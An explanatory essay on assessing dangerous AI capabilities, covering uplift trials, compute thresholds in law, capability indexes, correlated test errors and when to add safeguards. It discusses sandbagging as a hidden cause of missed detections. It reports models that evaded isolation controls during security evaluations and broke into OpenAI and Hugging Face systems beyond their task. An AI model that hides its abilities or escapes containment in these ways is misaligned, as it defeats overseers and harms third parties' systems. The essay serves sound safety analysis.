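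High scores on written biology tests can be a poor guide to how much a model helps novices in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the core steps, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet, although models of that period already did very well on written biology tests.

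But the trial doesn't rule out a substantial effect. The percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, far too few to exclude a doubling of the success rate. Participants with AI did somewhat better on most of the tasks. The models tested are more than a year old, and today's are much more capable.

#### Compute thresholds in law

Laws use an even more indirect proxy, the amount of computation used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A regulator can apply such a rule before anyone has tested the model, and a developer can't avoid it by running poor tests.

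Compute is only a loose guide to ability, though. The 41-fold gap in training efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found is wider than the tenfold difference between the two laws' thresholds. These thresholds mainly determine which developers must assess and report risks, and a rough proxy is adequate for that. But treating models below a threshold as safe would miss small models with unusually good training.

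Assessments required by different laws can also rest on the same evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes one process for assessing both "catastrophic" risks under California law and "systemic" risks under the EU AI Act. If weak elicitation causes that process to underestimate a model's capabilities, regulators in both jurisdictions will receive the same underestimate.

### Using a capability index to look for acceleration

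A general index bears more directly on AI research, because one of Anthropic's thresholds for that area concerns general progress. Anthropic will consider this threshold met if two conditions hold. First, AI capabilities advance, or are expected to advance, at twice both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate (over at least three generations of models) before AI contributed much to research. Second, it is plausible that automated research caused much of the increase.

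In Anthropic's example, if compute and better algorithms normally provide the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale each year, doubling the rate of progress would mean two years' progress in one, or an increase of about 81-fold. Doubling the number of researchers, or the work each of them does, would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

In its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an internal index adapted from Epoch AI's public capability index. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the public and internal data, so scores on the two indexes aren't comparable. The private benchmarks are less likely to have leaked. But their results come from one company's test settings, so a change in those settings could shift many scores at once and look like a change in the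 pace of progress.

Even a well-constructed index would have trouble detecting a doubling promptly. Epoch AI's interval for the 2024 acceleration, for example, includes both a modest speed-up and a tripling. An index also cannot distinguish advances that AI systems produced by doing the research from other advances, such as the arrival of reasoning models. To tell them apart, Anthropic would need other evidence, such as records of which experiments AI systems designed and ran, or comparisons of how quickly teams work with and without AI.

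The threshold's other criterion, replacing Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, doesn't depend on a trend. A developer could test it by giving AI systems and staff the same projects. Project results and trends have different weaknesses, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence than a second index.

### Evidence that fails for different reasons

The joint miss rate falls fastest when a developer adds evidence that doesn't share the existing tests' common cause of error. In the five-test example, a sixth automated test with the same weak elicitation leaves the rate at 10%. Expert testing that misses half of dangerous models is a much poorer detector than any of the five tests, but it would cut the rate to 5% if its misses were unrelated to the elicitation.

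| Evidence | Why it could miss a dangerous model | What it may share with other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | Weak prompts or tools, faulty scoring, questions that are too easy or off the point | Software and settings used for all the tests |
| Human uplift trials | Few participants, little time, users who don't know how to get good help | The version of the model, and sandbagging |
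| Expert red-teaming | Experts choose the wrong targets or run out of time | The developer's tools, and sandbagging |
| Outside evaluators | Limited access, or an early version of the model | Public benchmarks, and sandbagging |
| Recorded incidents | Nobody has tried the attack, or nobody has noticed it | Little, apart from safeguards that limit what the model does in use |

**Human uplift trials** compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. They are the most direct test of OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which concerns how much more a model helps novices than the tools available in 2021. Weak prompts are less of a flaw in these trials than in a benchmark, because novices' prompting is part of what the trial is meant to measure. The difficulty is that the trials need many participants. If 5% of people succeed without the model and 10% with it, a trial needs more than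 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get the most dangerous performance they can from a model. They can adapt when an approach fails, which an automated test usually can't, and they may notice that a score is low because of a software fault. Their success is strong evidence that the model has a capability, but how much a failure counts as evidence against it depends on their skill and the time they had.

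Outside evaluators reduce the risk that a developer's habits or incentives distort every result. Epoch AI and METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for autonomous capabilities, and Anthropic included their findings in its assessment. Results from two organisations are separate evidence only to the extent that their methods differ.

Recorded incidents avoid the problem of unrealistic tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models, running with reduced safeguards during internal security evaluations, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. This was direct evidence that the models could defeat real defences, but it came only after the damage. A lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety, particularly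 for a new model or for attacks that leave few traces.

Sandbagging appears in three rows of the table because it can affect any test that asks the model to perform. Suppose weak elicitation accounts for 8 points of the 10% shared miss rate and sandbagging for the other 2. If expert red-teamers caught four out of five of the models missed because of weak elicitation, the 8 points would fall to 1.6, but the 2 points from sandbagging would remain, for a total of 3.6%. Reducing the rate much further would require evidence about the model's honesty, for example from studying its internal workings or from training it on the dangerous task to see whether hidden ability emerges.

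### Acting before the evidence is complete

How much evidence a developer should wait for depends on what each mistake would cost. If a false alarm costs *F* and a miss costs *M*, safeguards are worthwhile when the probability *p* that the model is dangerous satisfies

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a dangerous capability is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should keep extra safeguards whenever the probability that the model has the capability exceeds about 1%. After five negative tests, the probability for the model in the earlier example is far below 1% if the tests' misses are independent, but 1.3% if they share a cause. The developer can therefore justify releasing the model without extra safeguards if the misses are independent, but not if they share a cause.

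OpenAI's response to Astra followed this logic. On 7 August, 25 days before it concluded that the model had reached the Critical level, OpenAI tightened its security, extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. It could have reversed all of these steps if it had found that the model had not reached that level, whereas waiting would have left the model under weaker controls for those weeks.

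The objection is that false alarms can have serious drawbacks too. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. OpenAI expects its safeguards to sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. A false alarm can reduce security if defenders lose a tool that attackers can get elsewhere. If each general improvement sets off every alarm, people will stop taking the alarms seriously.

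The response should therefore match the strength of the evidence. Correlated warning signs, such as a jump in a general index or in several similar benchmarks, are enough to justify closer monitoring, stronger security and more testing. Halting development or withholding a model for a long time has much larger downsides, so it needs better evidence, ideally a demonstration of the dangerous capability or results from methods with different weaknesses.

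The developer should also decide in advance what evidence would allow it to relax the safeguards. In the example, a sixth negative result from the same kind of test would leave the probability at 1.3%. A negative result from a test with the same error rates but no shared causes of error would lower it to 0.3%, below the level at which the safeguards are worth keeping. A positive result from that test would raise it to 17%.
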